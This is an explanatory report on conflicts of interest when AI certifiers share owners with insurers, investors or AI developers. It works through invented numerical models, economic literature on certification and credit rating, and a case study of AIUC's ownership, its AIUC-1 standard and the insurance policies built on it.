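# Conflicts of interest when AI certifiers share owners with insurers or AI developers

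## What do AI certifiers do, and what does it mean for one to share an owner?

An AI certifier vouches to others that an AI system or the company behind it meets a standard. This activity is generally called conformity assessment, which European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, defines as demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. Outside bodies were assessing ships, electrical goods and company accounts long before AI, because the people who depend on these things cannot judge them for themselves. The US standards agency NIST observes that a buyer cannot tell whether a manufactured part meets a requirement just by looking at it. An AI system is even harder to judge that way, and its developer may change it within days of the test.

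Many of the bodies that examine the most capable ("frontier") AI models do not issue certificates. They are evaluators, meaning bodies outside the developer that test a system or a safety practice and report what they find, with or without a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination that ends in assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets the relevant standard. It estimates that the dedicated workforce for examining frontier models is a few hundred people. Demand is rising, and six AI companies have made a legally non-binding pledge to hire an external auditor by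 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Some certifiers and evaluators belong to a group (a parent company and everything it controls) that also sells insurance on AI systems, holds shares in AI developers or builds AI itself. Shared ownership is a broader term that covers any case in which one party holds a stake in both the certifier and a firm that gains or loses from the certifier's decisions. It also includes cases in which the certifier or the firm holds a direct stake in the other. How much such a tie matters depends partly on which part of the certification work is done by the organization with that tie.

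### The jobs behind a certificate

The US National Academies distinguish certification from a manufacturer's own declaration that a product conforms and from testing by an independent laboratory, which a customer may demand as a condition of sale or a regulator may require. They define certification as formal verification by an unbiased third party, so a tie that puts the certifier's impartiality in doubt also puts in doubt whether its work counts as certification.

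Certification involves several jobs. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) splits an audit into developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it, and treats oversight of the auditor as a separate question. In its example of an AI model test, someone first selects or builds a set of benchmarks (standard tasks with scores) to suit the purpose of the audit, which may take specialist knowledge of, say, biological or nuclear risks. Running the model on the benchmarks is mostly engineering work, such as formatting the data and connecting the test software to the model. Someone then judges the scores, decides whether more tests or corrections are necessary, and writes the report. One body can do all of this, or several can share it. In cybersecurity audits of US nuclear plants, public bodies oversee the auditors and judge the evidence, which internal staff help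 to collect.

The table sets out the jobs that matter for ownership. Its example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages AI.

| Job | What the work involves | Who does it for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the standard | Choosing the requirements and how to check them | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC |
| Testing | Running the system and recording what it does | Little of this: the standard concerns the company's management, not the behaviour of a model |
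| Gathering evidence | Reading documents, interviewing staff, examining records | A certification body |
| Deciding | Weighing the evidence and granting or refusing the certificate | The same certification body |
| Accrediting | Checking that the certifier is competent and impartial | A separate accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States |
| Selling cover | Offering insurance that depends on the result | No one within the scheme |

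The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the company's documents and the design of its management system, then examine whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years. A draft ISO standard on certification schemes in general also treats surveillance, the checking that continues after a certificate is issued, as a separate step.

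Other schemes combine the jobs. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Outside firms such as Schellman collect evidence and write reports.

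### Who relies on the result

A hospital that wants to use an AI agent usually cannot test it properly, and a certifier's verdict that all buyers can use saves each of them the cost of trying. Insurers can use the same verdict to decide whether to cover a system and at what price. Brundage and colleagues note that AI risks are new, poorly characterised and possibly catastrophic, and that some insurers exclude them altogether. Audits could give insurers standardised data for pricing cover for developers and for the businesses that build on their models. Regulators and government purchasers rely on certifiers where they lack the staff or access to reach their own verdicts, and investors use certifiers' verdicts to judge what they are buying. The public is in the weakest position, because the people a system affects usually never see the certificate, did not choose the certifier and have no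 contract with anyone involved.

Nearly all of these readers see less than the certifier saw. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to a company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. There are good reasons to withhold the details, which may include trade secrets or instructions for misuse. But outsiders who cannot check the reasoning have to rely on what they know about the certifier, including who owns it.

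### Insurance in plain terms

Several of the ties in AI certification involve insurers, and their effect depends on who pays for harm. For example, a hypothetical developer, Calder, sells an AI agent to hospitals and pays an insurer, Pell, a $400,000 premium for a year's cover. The policy limit, the most Pell will pay however large the harm, is $10 million. The agent then corrupts patient records, causing $25 million in harm. Pell pays $10million, and the other $15 million falls on Calder, or on the hospitals and their patients if Calder cannot pay.

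Pell may not bear the whole $10 million either. Insurers routinely buy reinsurance, which means they give another insurer part of the premium and that insurer promises to pay part of the losses. If reinsurers have taken 80 per cent of this policy, they pay $8 million, and Pell's retained risk, the share of insured losses that it pays itself, is $2 million.

Calder might be dealing with a managing general agent rather than an insurer. Such an agent prices and sells insurance on behalf of insurers who carry most or all of the losses (in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the term is coverholder). Suppose one sold Calder its policy for a 20 per cent commission. It would earn $80,000 and, if it took on none of the risk, pay nothing towards the $10 million. It would still lose business if insurers stopped trusting its judgement and withdrew, but that loss would be slower and less certain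 than a claim.

### Forms of shared ownership

Shared ownership is clearest when one parent company controls both firms. Suppose a holding company owns all of the insurer Pell and all of Northgate, an invented certifier. It appoints both boards, sets both budgets and combines their profits. When Northgate passes a system and Pell insures it, the same owner collects both the certification fee and the premium.

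A minority stake gives its owner a share of a company's gains but not control over it. Suppose Northgate, a certifier, owns 3 per cent of Calder, a developer worth $20 billion, and refusing the certificate would cut Calder's value by 5 per cent, or $1 billion. Northgate would lose $30 million on its shares, which is 60 times its fee if it charges $500,000 for the work. Calder could also own part of Northgate.

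The two firms may share an investor even if neither owns a stake in the other. A venture fund that backed both as start-ups might own 15 per cent of Northgate and 6 per cent of Calder. The fund controls neither firm, but it gains when Calder passes, and Northgate may want more money from the fund in its next funding round.

Founders or staff can also own shares. For example, Northgate's lead tester might have left a job at Calder with stock. Brundage and colleagues report that many frontier AI experts hold equity in the developers, and that former employees of private companies find it difficult to sell at short notice. They separate direct equity from indirect equity, which is held through an exchange-traded fund or through shares in another company that owns part of the developer. The distinction is useful but gives little indication of how large a holding is. A tiny stake in a developer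 held through a broad fund is unlikely to sway anyone, but a large holding in a company that owns a fifth of the developer might.

A certifier and another company can also be linked through a donor who owns shares. Suppose Northgate is a charity that gets 40 per cent of its budget from a foundation whose founder still has a fortune in Calder stock. This is a borderline case of shared ownership, because nobody owns a charity and so the donor strictly has no stake in Northgate. It belongs with the other cases because a donor can end the funding much as a parent company can. It is also realistic, since AI assessment organisations rely largely on philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

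### Conflict of interest and independence

Northgate has done nothing wrong in any of these examples. A conflict of interest is a constant pressure on judgement that exists from the day someone acquires the interest, whatever the certifier then does. The international ethics board for accountants, IESBA (2024), lists conflicts of interest separately from bias among the things that can compromise an accountant's objectivity.

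Suppose Northgate certifies that Calder's agent never discloses patient records, and the agent does disclose them. The cause could be a simple mistake, such as running the checks on last month's version. It could also be bias, or skewed judgement, which can occur without any financial interest. For example, the tester may have read Calder's own favourable results first and given the later, worse ones too little weight, which IESBA's code describes as anchoring. If the tester saw the leak and signed anyway, it is fraud. A conflict of interest, by contrast, is a fact about the tester's position. It makes bias more likely and fraud more tempting, but it exists even if the agent is safe and the certificate is correct. A run of correct certificates therefore does not rule out a conflict, and a single wrong one is not enough to show that a conflict did harm.

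The AI companies' September 2026 accord with the White House called for an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Accountants have worked out in some detail what "independent" requires. Independence in fact, which IESBA calls independence of mind, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor had lost integrity, objectivity or scepticism. This third party need not be an accountant, but understands the work and weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or ought to know, including any ties the auditor has kept secret. An auditor therefore doesn't fail the test merely because uninformed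 people are suspicious.

Auditors need both kinds of independence, according to *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants. Both matter because a hospital cannot inspect a tester's state of mind, but it can ask who owns the testing company.

IESBA names five threats to independence, and ownership bears most directly on two of them. The self-interest threat is the risk that a certifier favours a verdict because it or its owner gains from it, as Northgate does with its $30 million. The self-review threat is the risk that a certifier is too lenient about something it or its group designed, built or advised on. If a sister company of Northgate wrote the filter that should stop Calder's agent from disclosing records, Northgate would be checking its own group's work. It might judge the filter leniently even with no money at stake, because its staff share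 the assumptions of the people who built it. IESBA's definition covers earlier work by anyone in the accountant's own firm or employing organisation, but for a certifier inside a group it has to cover sister companies as well.

The remaining threats (advocacy, familiarity and intimidation) can arise even where nobody owns any shares. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says evaluators who work inside a developer get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

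### Who pays and who owns

The client-pays problem is the pressure a certifier faces when the firm it judges both chooses and pays it, and it can arise without any ownership tie. According to Stein and colleagues, auditors chosen by the firm they audit tend to be lenient so that it will choose them again, whereas publicly appointed auditors have reason to compete on quality. Zeltser sees the same pressure around SOC 2, a widely used attestation of service companies' controls, where audit firms seek repeat business by promising a fast and easy process. A fixed fee does not remove the pressure because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

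The usual remedy for the client-pays problem is to have someone else pay the certifier. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funding pools that a regulator administers, business users in high-stakes sectors and levies on the whole industry. If a regulator collected a levy from every developer, used it to pay Northgate's $500,000 fee and assigned Northgate to Calder by lot, Calder could no longer hire or dismiss its certifier, which would solve that problem. But Northgate would still own 3 per cent of Calder and would still lose $30 million if it refused the certificate. Selling the shares would remove this second conflict, but if Calder went back to choosing and paying Northgate, Northgate would again be under pressure to please its client.

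A client also presses the certifier only for a pass, while an owner may want either result. For example, a parent that builds a rival to Calder's agent would gain if Calder's agent failed. A certifier can also spread its work over many clients or drop a demanding one, but it cannot drop its parent.

Payment and ownership are easiest to confuse when an insurer pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers well suited to pay for audits because they have strong financial reasons to measure risk accurately. That holds when an insurer hires an outside certifier and bears the losses itself. If the insurer instead owns the certifier, earns a premium on each system that passes and transfers most of the losses to reinsurers, the client no longer controls the certifier's fee, but the owner's interest in passing systems creates a self-interest threat.

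## How can an owner's interests change what a certificate says?

A group that owns both a certifier and an insurer can make money from the same AI system in several ways. It charges for the test, sells the policy, earns commission on any risk it passes to reinsurers and may hold shares in the developer. The illustrative model below, which uses invented figures, adds up these sums and compares the total with what society gains or loses. A holding company that owns the certifier Northgate and the insurer Pell has to decide whether to certify an AI agent built by Calder.

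If the group certifies the agent, it gains:

> fee + retained premium + commission on the premium passed on + (stake × rise in the developer's value) − (retained share × probability of loss × insured loss) − expected loss of reputation

The retained premium is the part of the premium that the group keeps in return for the risk it keeps. Society gains:

> benefit − (probability × total harm)

If the group refuses, both sums are zero. The group's sum excludes the benefit to the agent's users. It includes harm only up to the policy limit and in proportion to the risk that the group retains.

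### Passing systems that should fail

Northgate's fee is $100,000, Pell's premium is $200,000 and the policy limit is $10 million. The agent would bring $2 million in benefits. It has a 5 per cent chance of causing $50 million in harm, except in the "rare catastrophe" column, where it has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion. The expected loss of reputation is zero for now. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

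| | Group keeps all the risk | Group keeps 10% of the risk | Rare catastrophe, group keeps all the risk | Group keeps all the risk and owns 1% of Calder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Retained premium | 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Commission | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain on the stake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Expected claims | −500 | −50 | −100 | −500 |
| **Group's gain** | **−200** | **+106** | **+200** | **+2,800** |
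| **Society's gain** | **−500** | **−500** | **−8,000** | **−500** |

Society should refuse the agent because the expected harm of $2.5 million exceeds the benefit. A group that keeps all the insurance risk also refuses it. The group ignores $40 million of the possible $50 million in harm, but the chance of paying the other $10 million is enough to deter it.

Reinsurance reverses the decision. If reinsurers take 90 per cent of the risk and pay the group a 20 per cent commission on their $180,000 share of the premium, the group's expected claims fall to $50,000 while the fee stays the same. Certifying now earns the group $106,000, although the agent is just as dangerous. With these figures, the group refuses to certify only if it keeps more than about 41 per cent of the risk.

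In the catastrophe case, the group certifies the agent even if it keeps all the risk. The agent costs society $8 million on average, but the group's expected claims are only $100,000 because the policy pays at most $10 million of a $1 billion harm. At the same premium, the group would refuse to certify the agent if the limit were above $30 million, but an insurer would normally charge more for a higher limit.

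An exclusion, a clause that removes a type of harm from the policy, has a stronger effect than a low limit because it cuts the group's expected claims for that harm to zero. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers are beginning to write exclusions for AI risks. It predicts that the largest harms, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over AI, will need special institutions and government backstops. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the upper limit of commercial insurability at $20 billion. It finds that insurers work harder to prevent losses when policy limits are large and the risks catastrophic, because they cannot afford to wait and learn from claims. Trout works at AIUC, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but his finding about limits counts against the small policies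 that are easiest to sell.

The largest gain in the table comes from shares. Approval raises Calder's value by $300 million, so a group with a 1 per cent stake gains $3 million, 15 times what it expects to lose on the certificate and the policy together. A stake of 0.07 per cent would be enough to change its decision. An insurer's caution is therefore weak protection if its owner also holds even a small stake in a valuable developer.

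The model's fixed premium may make the insurer look stricter than it is. Pell could respond to a dangerous agent by charging $600,000 for the policy. If Calder paid, a group that kept all the risk would certify the agent because it would gain $200,000, and society would still lose $500,000. A higher premium gives Calder a reason to make the agent safer if that would lower the price, but it stops the launch only if Calder decides the agent is no longer worth selling.

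The model also assumes that the group cares only about money. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* instead models a certifier that maximises a weighted sum of its own revenue and social welfare when it judges a product's environmental quality. The more weight it gives to revenue, the stronger its incentive to mislead consumers. A certifier with a charitable mission or strict professional standards might therefore refuse the agent even where the table shows a gain.

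### Failing systems that should pass

An owner's interests can also make a certifier too strict. An agent with the same $2 million benefit and a 4 per cent chance of causing $10 million in harm would bring society an expected net gain of $1.6 million. But a group that kept all the risk would collect $300,000 and expect to pay $400,000 in claims, so it would refuse unless Pell could raise the premium. Hospitals would then go without a useful product because Pell would pay the claims without receiving the product's benefits.

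The group might instead own a developer, Tern, whose agent competes with Calder's. Calder's agent has only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $5 million in harm, and certifying it would earn the group $295,000 from the fee and the policy. But approval would cut Tern's value by $4 million, so the group is better off failing Calder's agent. Society then loses almost all of the $2 million benefit.

Wrongful failures are harder to discover than wrongful passes. A dangerous agent that passes may eventually cause an accident that somebody investigates, but a safe agent that never reaches the market leaves no such evidence. Calder could complain, but its complaint would be weak evidence because every developer that fails has a reason to complain.

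### Pressure without a false statement

Northgate can favour its owner without writing anything untrue, because its staff make many choices, such as what the certificate covers. They might examine how Calder's agent looks up patient records but leave out its email tool, where a leak is more likely. The certificate would be accurate about what Northgate examined, but a hospital that saw only a seal on Calder's website would probably assume it covered the whole agent.

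Northgate has similar discretion over which tests to run. It can use tests on which the agent is known to do well and skip an expensive search for rare failures. A certifier may have reason to do this even if nobody else owns it. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) models a monopoly certifier that sells contracts with different prices and tests to sellers who know something about their own quality. If the certifier offers weak sellers an informative test, strong sellers want that contract too, since they are more likely to get a good result. The certifier must then let strong sellers keep more money so that they still choose their own, more expensive contract. It avoids part of this cost by testing less, even though tests are free in the model. In the main worked example, it runs no informative tests, and buyers learn about quality only from the price each seller chose to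 pay for its certificate.

How much a buyer learns from a pass depends on the pass mark. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture much of the value in the market. As an extreme case, suppose agents' values to a buyer are spread evenly from nothing to $1 million, and only the developers know what each agent is worth. The certifier offers a certificate for just under $500,000 to any agent worth more than nothing. Buyers assume that an agent without a certificate is worthless, so nearly every developer pays. Buyers then value a certified agent at the average, $500,000, which is what they would have paid without a certifier. Almost all of that money goes to the certifier. Corrao finds that the result does not extend to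 certifiers that depend on information from the client which they cannot verify. Those certifiers do best by disclosing more and leaving the client some of the gain.

Certifiers often report only a pass or fail. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety tester, typically keep exact test results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the expected energy cost. A coarse grade such as pass or fail makes it hard for outsiders to notice that an owner has lowered the pass mark. But it can also protect the certifier, because a seller has less reason to offer a bribe for a certificate that reveals little. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds conditions under which less precise certificates help a certifier stay credible.

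An owner who wanted a quick pass could tell its certifier to accept a testing period that an independent certifier would refuse as too short, which would limit what the testers could find. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model, with spot checks, to collect public information on how long outside evaluators had access to new models before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in February 2026. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5, the longest documented access among recent models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. The developers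 controlled access in these cases, and there is no sign that an owner interfered.

The wording of a report can also make weak evidence sound strong. If Calder's agent leaks a record once in every 200 attempts on average, Northgate has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no leaks in 200 attempts. Northgate could then truthfully write "We found no leaks", but many readers would take this to mean that the agent does not leak. A right to approve the text gives the developer, or a shared owner, a chance to choose the more favourable wording. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was produced under agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve the industry-level publication, which METR describes as a meaningful improvement.

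An agent that fails a test may pass a retest by luck. If an unsafe agent has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test, it has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. Northgate could allow two retests and publish only the pass. Clients can get a similar result by going to several certifiers, a practice known in credit rating as ratings shopping. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro explain in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010) that a bond issuer typically paid a rating agency only if it wanted the rating published, and could ask another agency if it was unhappy with the first.

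The pressure on a certifier continues after it issues a certificate. If Northgate learns of a serious leak four months later, withdrawing the certificate might wipe out the $3 million gain on its owner's stake and would mean admitting that Northgate's earlier judgement was wrong. Pell's interest is mixed, since withdrawal might prevent further claims but could also alert patients who do not yet know they have been harmed.

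### Reputation as a check

The usual answer to these worries is that a certifier caught favouring its owner would lose its customers. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes that legal scholars have usually asserted that reputation makes certifiers who stay in the market nearly infallible. The model can be used to estimate how much reputation would have to be worth to prevent a wrongful pass, assuming that one comes to light only if the agent causes an accident. The group that keeps 10 per cent of the risk gains $106,000 by certifying and has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, so it refuses only if exposure would cost it more than $2.12 million. In the catastrophe case, where exposure is rarer, the figure is $20 million. For the group with shares in Calder it is $56 million, which equals Northgate's fees, before costs, on 560 certificates.

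Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when such a threat is enough. In his model, a new producer arrives in each period with a product whose quality lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The certifier can inspect it honestly for a fee, or accept a bribe and give it the top grade. Buyers discover the true quality after they have used the product and never trust a certifier again once it has lied. Honesty then survives only if

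> δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

Here δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next period, p is the fee, c is the cost of an inspection, and λ is what a one-dollar bribe is worth to the certifier. The bribe is worth less than a dollar if it has to be paid in some wasteful, indirect form.

Suppose inspections cost nothing and the fee is 0.25, which maximizes an honest monopolist's profit. Half of the producers buy a certificate, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per period. A weak producer would pay up to 0.75 for a false top grade, because its product would sell for 1 instead of 0.25. If the certifier gets the bribe's full value, one lie is worth six periods of honest profit, and the certifier stays honest only if δ is at least 0.86. If it gets only a fifth of that value, a δ of 0.55 is enough to keep it honest.

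Ownership matters because it affects λ. Strausz's example of λ = 1 is Sony Pictures, which invented favourable reviews of its own films and attributed them to a real newspaper, so the producer was also the certifier. A parent that owns all of a certifier and all of a developer is in much the same position. It doesn't need to disguise a bribe as a consulting contract, because the profits from a false certificate already belong to it. A parent with a minority stake in the developer gets only a share of those profits, but that share can be large in dollars, as with the $3 million gain.

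Strausz also finds that a certifier has more reason to stay honest if it expects many future jobs at high fees. Honesty may even require a fee above the monopoly price, and price competition tends to leave a single certifier in the market. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but he assumes that they commit to a disclosure rule, while Strausz allows them to lie. Competition can therefore make honest certifiers more informative while giving each of them less future business to lose by lying.

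The same reasoning led Strausz to doubt a well-known remedy for conflicts of interest, the separation of auditing from consulting, which the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 introduced after Enron collapsed. Strausz suggests that separation could make auditors easier to corrupt, because it reduces the future income they earn by being honest. But Enron also allegedly used consulting contracts to reward its auditor, Arthur Andersen, so separation removes a form of bribery as well as some of the income that auditors would lose by being dishonest. A similar case for leaving Northgate and Pell together would have to show that Pell's customers would leave if Northgate lied.

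These results depend on buyers discovering every lie, which is unlikely with AI. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of disaster will probably cause none, so its certificate will look correct. Bolton and colleagues instead assume that investors can recognise a false rating only if the bond defaults. In their model, a rating agency inflates its rating whenever its fee exceeds what it expects to lose from a damaged reputation. This happens more in booms, when defaults are rare and more investors take ratings at face value, and with large or repeat clients. Frontier AI has few developers, so each is likely to be a large client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors in this field could easily keep every client below 10 or 15 per cent of their revenue. In the Bolton model, two competing agencies also serve the market worse than one across a wide range of parameter values, because bond issuers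 can shop between them.

The source of a certifier's income matters as well as the amount. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if a large enough part of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. An evaluator that works only on frontier models has no such outside income. A large group that owns a certifier has plenty of other income, but the result applies to it only if a scandal at the certifier would damage the rest of the group. If the damage would stay with the certifier, the group can profit from its shares in Calder at the expense of Northgate's reputation.

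When a certifier helps design what it judges, concern for its reputation must also counter the bias of reviewing its own work. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) models a rating agency that both designs securities and rates them for investors, some of whom are allowed to buy only securities above a minimum quality. In the model, raising that minimum increases rating inflation. A law requiring certificates for hospital AI could likewise lead a certifier to inflate its assessments if its sister company builds the AI's safety filters, although the model concerns bonds and nobody has tested the comparison.

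In a model by Bolton and colleagues, making issuers pay a rating agency before they see the rating removes the agency's incentive to inflate it. Issuers can still shop for the best rating unless agencies must disclose every rating they produce. Up-front payment would also reduce the agency's incentive to invest in accurate methods. For the group that keeps 10 per cent of the risk, an up-front fee would cut the gain from passing Calder's agent from $106,000 to $6,000, since Northgate would receive its $100,000 either way. But the group that keeps all the risk and owns 1 per cent of Calder would still gain $2.7 million from a pass.

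Another approach is to make the certifier's pay depend on what it misses. *Both eyes open* (2023) models private companies that regulate AI developers on a government's behalf. In the model, regulation works well when the government pays these companies unless they fail to detect unsafe behaviour, but becomes unstable when it pays them only for detecting it. Generous incentives can also lead to overregulation. An insurer that retains its own risk has roughly the first kind of contract, because it keeps the premium unless an accident reveals a danger it missed.

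## Does insuring what you certify make you more careful?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies AI agents and earns money when their developers buy insurance. Its founders believe the insurance keeps the company honest, because a certifier that loses money when a certified agent fails has a reason to test agents properly. Whether they are right depends largely on how much of the loss AIUC bears.

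### From standard to policy

AIUC launched its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025, with about 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani said they had met more than 500 people at companies that deploy AI to learn what worried them. Firms that AIUC certifies also help to shape the standard. Dattani listed them among the people who suggest changes each quarter, and KPMG, when it announced its own certificate, said it would join AIUC's consortium of more than 250 security leaders. Agent builders know which safeguards work, but they also benefit from requirements they already meet.

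A developer that wants a certificate and a policy goes through these steps:

1. The developer chooses which agent to submit. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the developer also has a say in which tools and data the certificate covers.
2. AIUC compares the agent with the standard and quotes a price. Kvist confirmed that fees run from five figures to six.
3. AIUC helps the developer to close the gaps it has found.
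4. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts, usually in several rounds.
5. An outside auditor, which AIUC has accredited and the developer has chosen, examines code, settings, logs and company policies and writes a report.
6. The auditor sends the report to AIUC, as the accounting firm Sensiba explains, and AIUC issues the certificate. It lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.
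7. The developer can buy insurance through AIUC, on terms that depend on the results.

Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance that most organisations finish the assessment in four to eight weeks.

The third and fourth steps create a self-review threat. Kvist said that some attacks succeed up to 25 per cent of the time in the first round, and that the rate often falls by 90 per cent after AIUC helps add filters or monitoring. This helps the developer's customers, but AIUC is then grading repairs it recommended, and a poor second result would reflect badly on its advice.

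The outside auditor is a limited check on this because it depends on AIUC for accreditation. BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, but separate American, Dutch and British bodies accredit it for the ISO standard.

### The first policy and the accountants' scheme

On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voice agents, announced the first insurance policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC had run 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs' agents in 14 risk categories. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks and financial losses that result from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The ElevenLabs announcement attributes the cover to unnamed "leading insurers" and gives no policy limit or exclusions.

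If AIUC spread the 5,835 tests evenly, each category had about 417. A flaw that shows up once in every 1,000 attempts would have a 66 per cent chance of going undetected in 417 tests. ElevenLabs says that its platform runs more than three million agents, so a flaw that rare could still cause thousands of failures. Failures would be rarer in ordinary use than in the tests, because the tests are deliberately hostile and most callers are not. Even so, 5,835 tests is a small number compared with the amount of use that the policy insures.

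ElevenLabs says agents that customers build on its platform are already up to 75 per cent of the way to certification, and one customer finished in four weeks. The shared safeguards save work, but one mistake in them could produce claims from many policyholders at once.

In 2026, AIUC also partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the scheme is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027. Accountants who take part will be bound by their profession's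 independence rules. But if AIUC continues to run the tests and issue the AIUC-1 certificate, those rules will not bind AIUC, which has the largest interest in the result.

### Who owns AIUC

AIUC's first funding round, worth $15 million, came from people with close links to AI developers. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that Nat Friedman led the round through his venture firm NFDG and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. Friedman invested in June 2025 and then joined Meta's new AI laboratory. According to the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, other backers include Cosmos Ventures, the venture firms Emergence and Terrain, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026 but does not name the investors.

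Friedman's stake matters most for the ElevenLabs certificate. He had co-led ElevenLabs's funding round in 2023, so the first company to buy AIUC-backed insurance shared an early investor with the company that certified it. Nothing suggests that this affected the tests, and a minority investor in both firms could not have ordered AIUC to pass anyone. Still, a buyer of voice agents would want to know about the tie.

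Mann's investment creates a looser tie. AIUC mainly certifies companies that build agents on other firms' models, and Anthropic is a leading supplier of those models. Certificates that help these agents sell therefore also bring Anthropic some revenue. The tie would be much closer if AIUC certified the models themselves, which Dattani said could work in the same way. Anthropic's deputy security chief is already, in his words, "deeply involved" in shaping AIUC-1.

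The founders also have links to AI organizations. Kvist joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and sales hire, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, the non-profit evaluator. Dattani's job there gave him relevant experience but no shares in a developer. Goldman does not report whether Kvist still holds Anthropic stock, which is the important fact in his case.

AIUC also funds AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI developers. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, is lead author on the auditing paper that describes insurers as well suited to pay for audits. That recommendation may be right, but it favours one of the institute's funders.

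### Does AIUC bear the losses?

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser reports the security researcher Zack Korman's argument that combining so many jobs in one company creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser himself objects to the developer's freedom to define what it submits, its choice of auditor, and AIUC's chain of incentives, which he compares to issuer-paid credit rating before 2008.

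Kvist's reply to the comparison is that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, so no mechanism made it pay for the risks it helped to create, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". His argument holds only if AIUC bears losses when a certified agent fails, the losses arrive soon enough for AIUC to learn from them, insured losses reflect real harm, and AIUC cannot avoid paying through exclusions or disputed claims.

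The founders' description weakens the first premise. Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, so its partner insurers would carry the losses and pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies. After large losses, AIUC would receive much less, or nothing. Neither founder said what share of the profit AIUC would get or whether it would keep any of the insured risk.

Some invented figures show how such a contract works. Suppose a managing general agent certifies 50 developers for $100,000 each and sells each a policy with a $200,000 premium. The agent earns $5 million in certification fees. The insurers collect $10 million in premiums, have $3 million in costs besides claims, and give the agent 20 per cent of any profit. If claims are $2 million, the insurers make $5 million and the agent's share is $1 million. If claims are $7 million, there is no profit to share. If claims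 are $40 million, the insurers lose $33 million and the agent still keeps its $5 million in fees.

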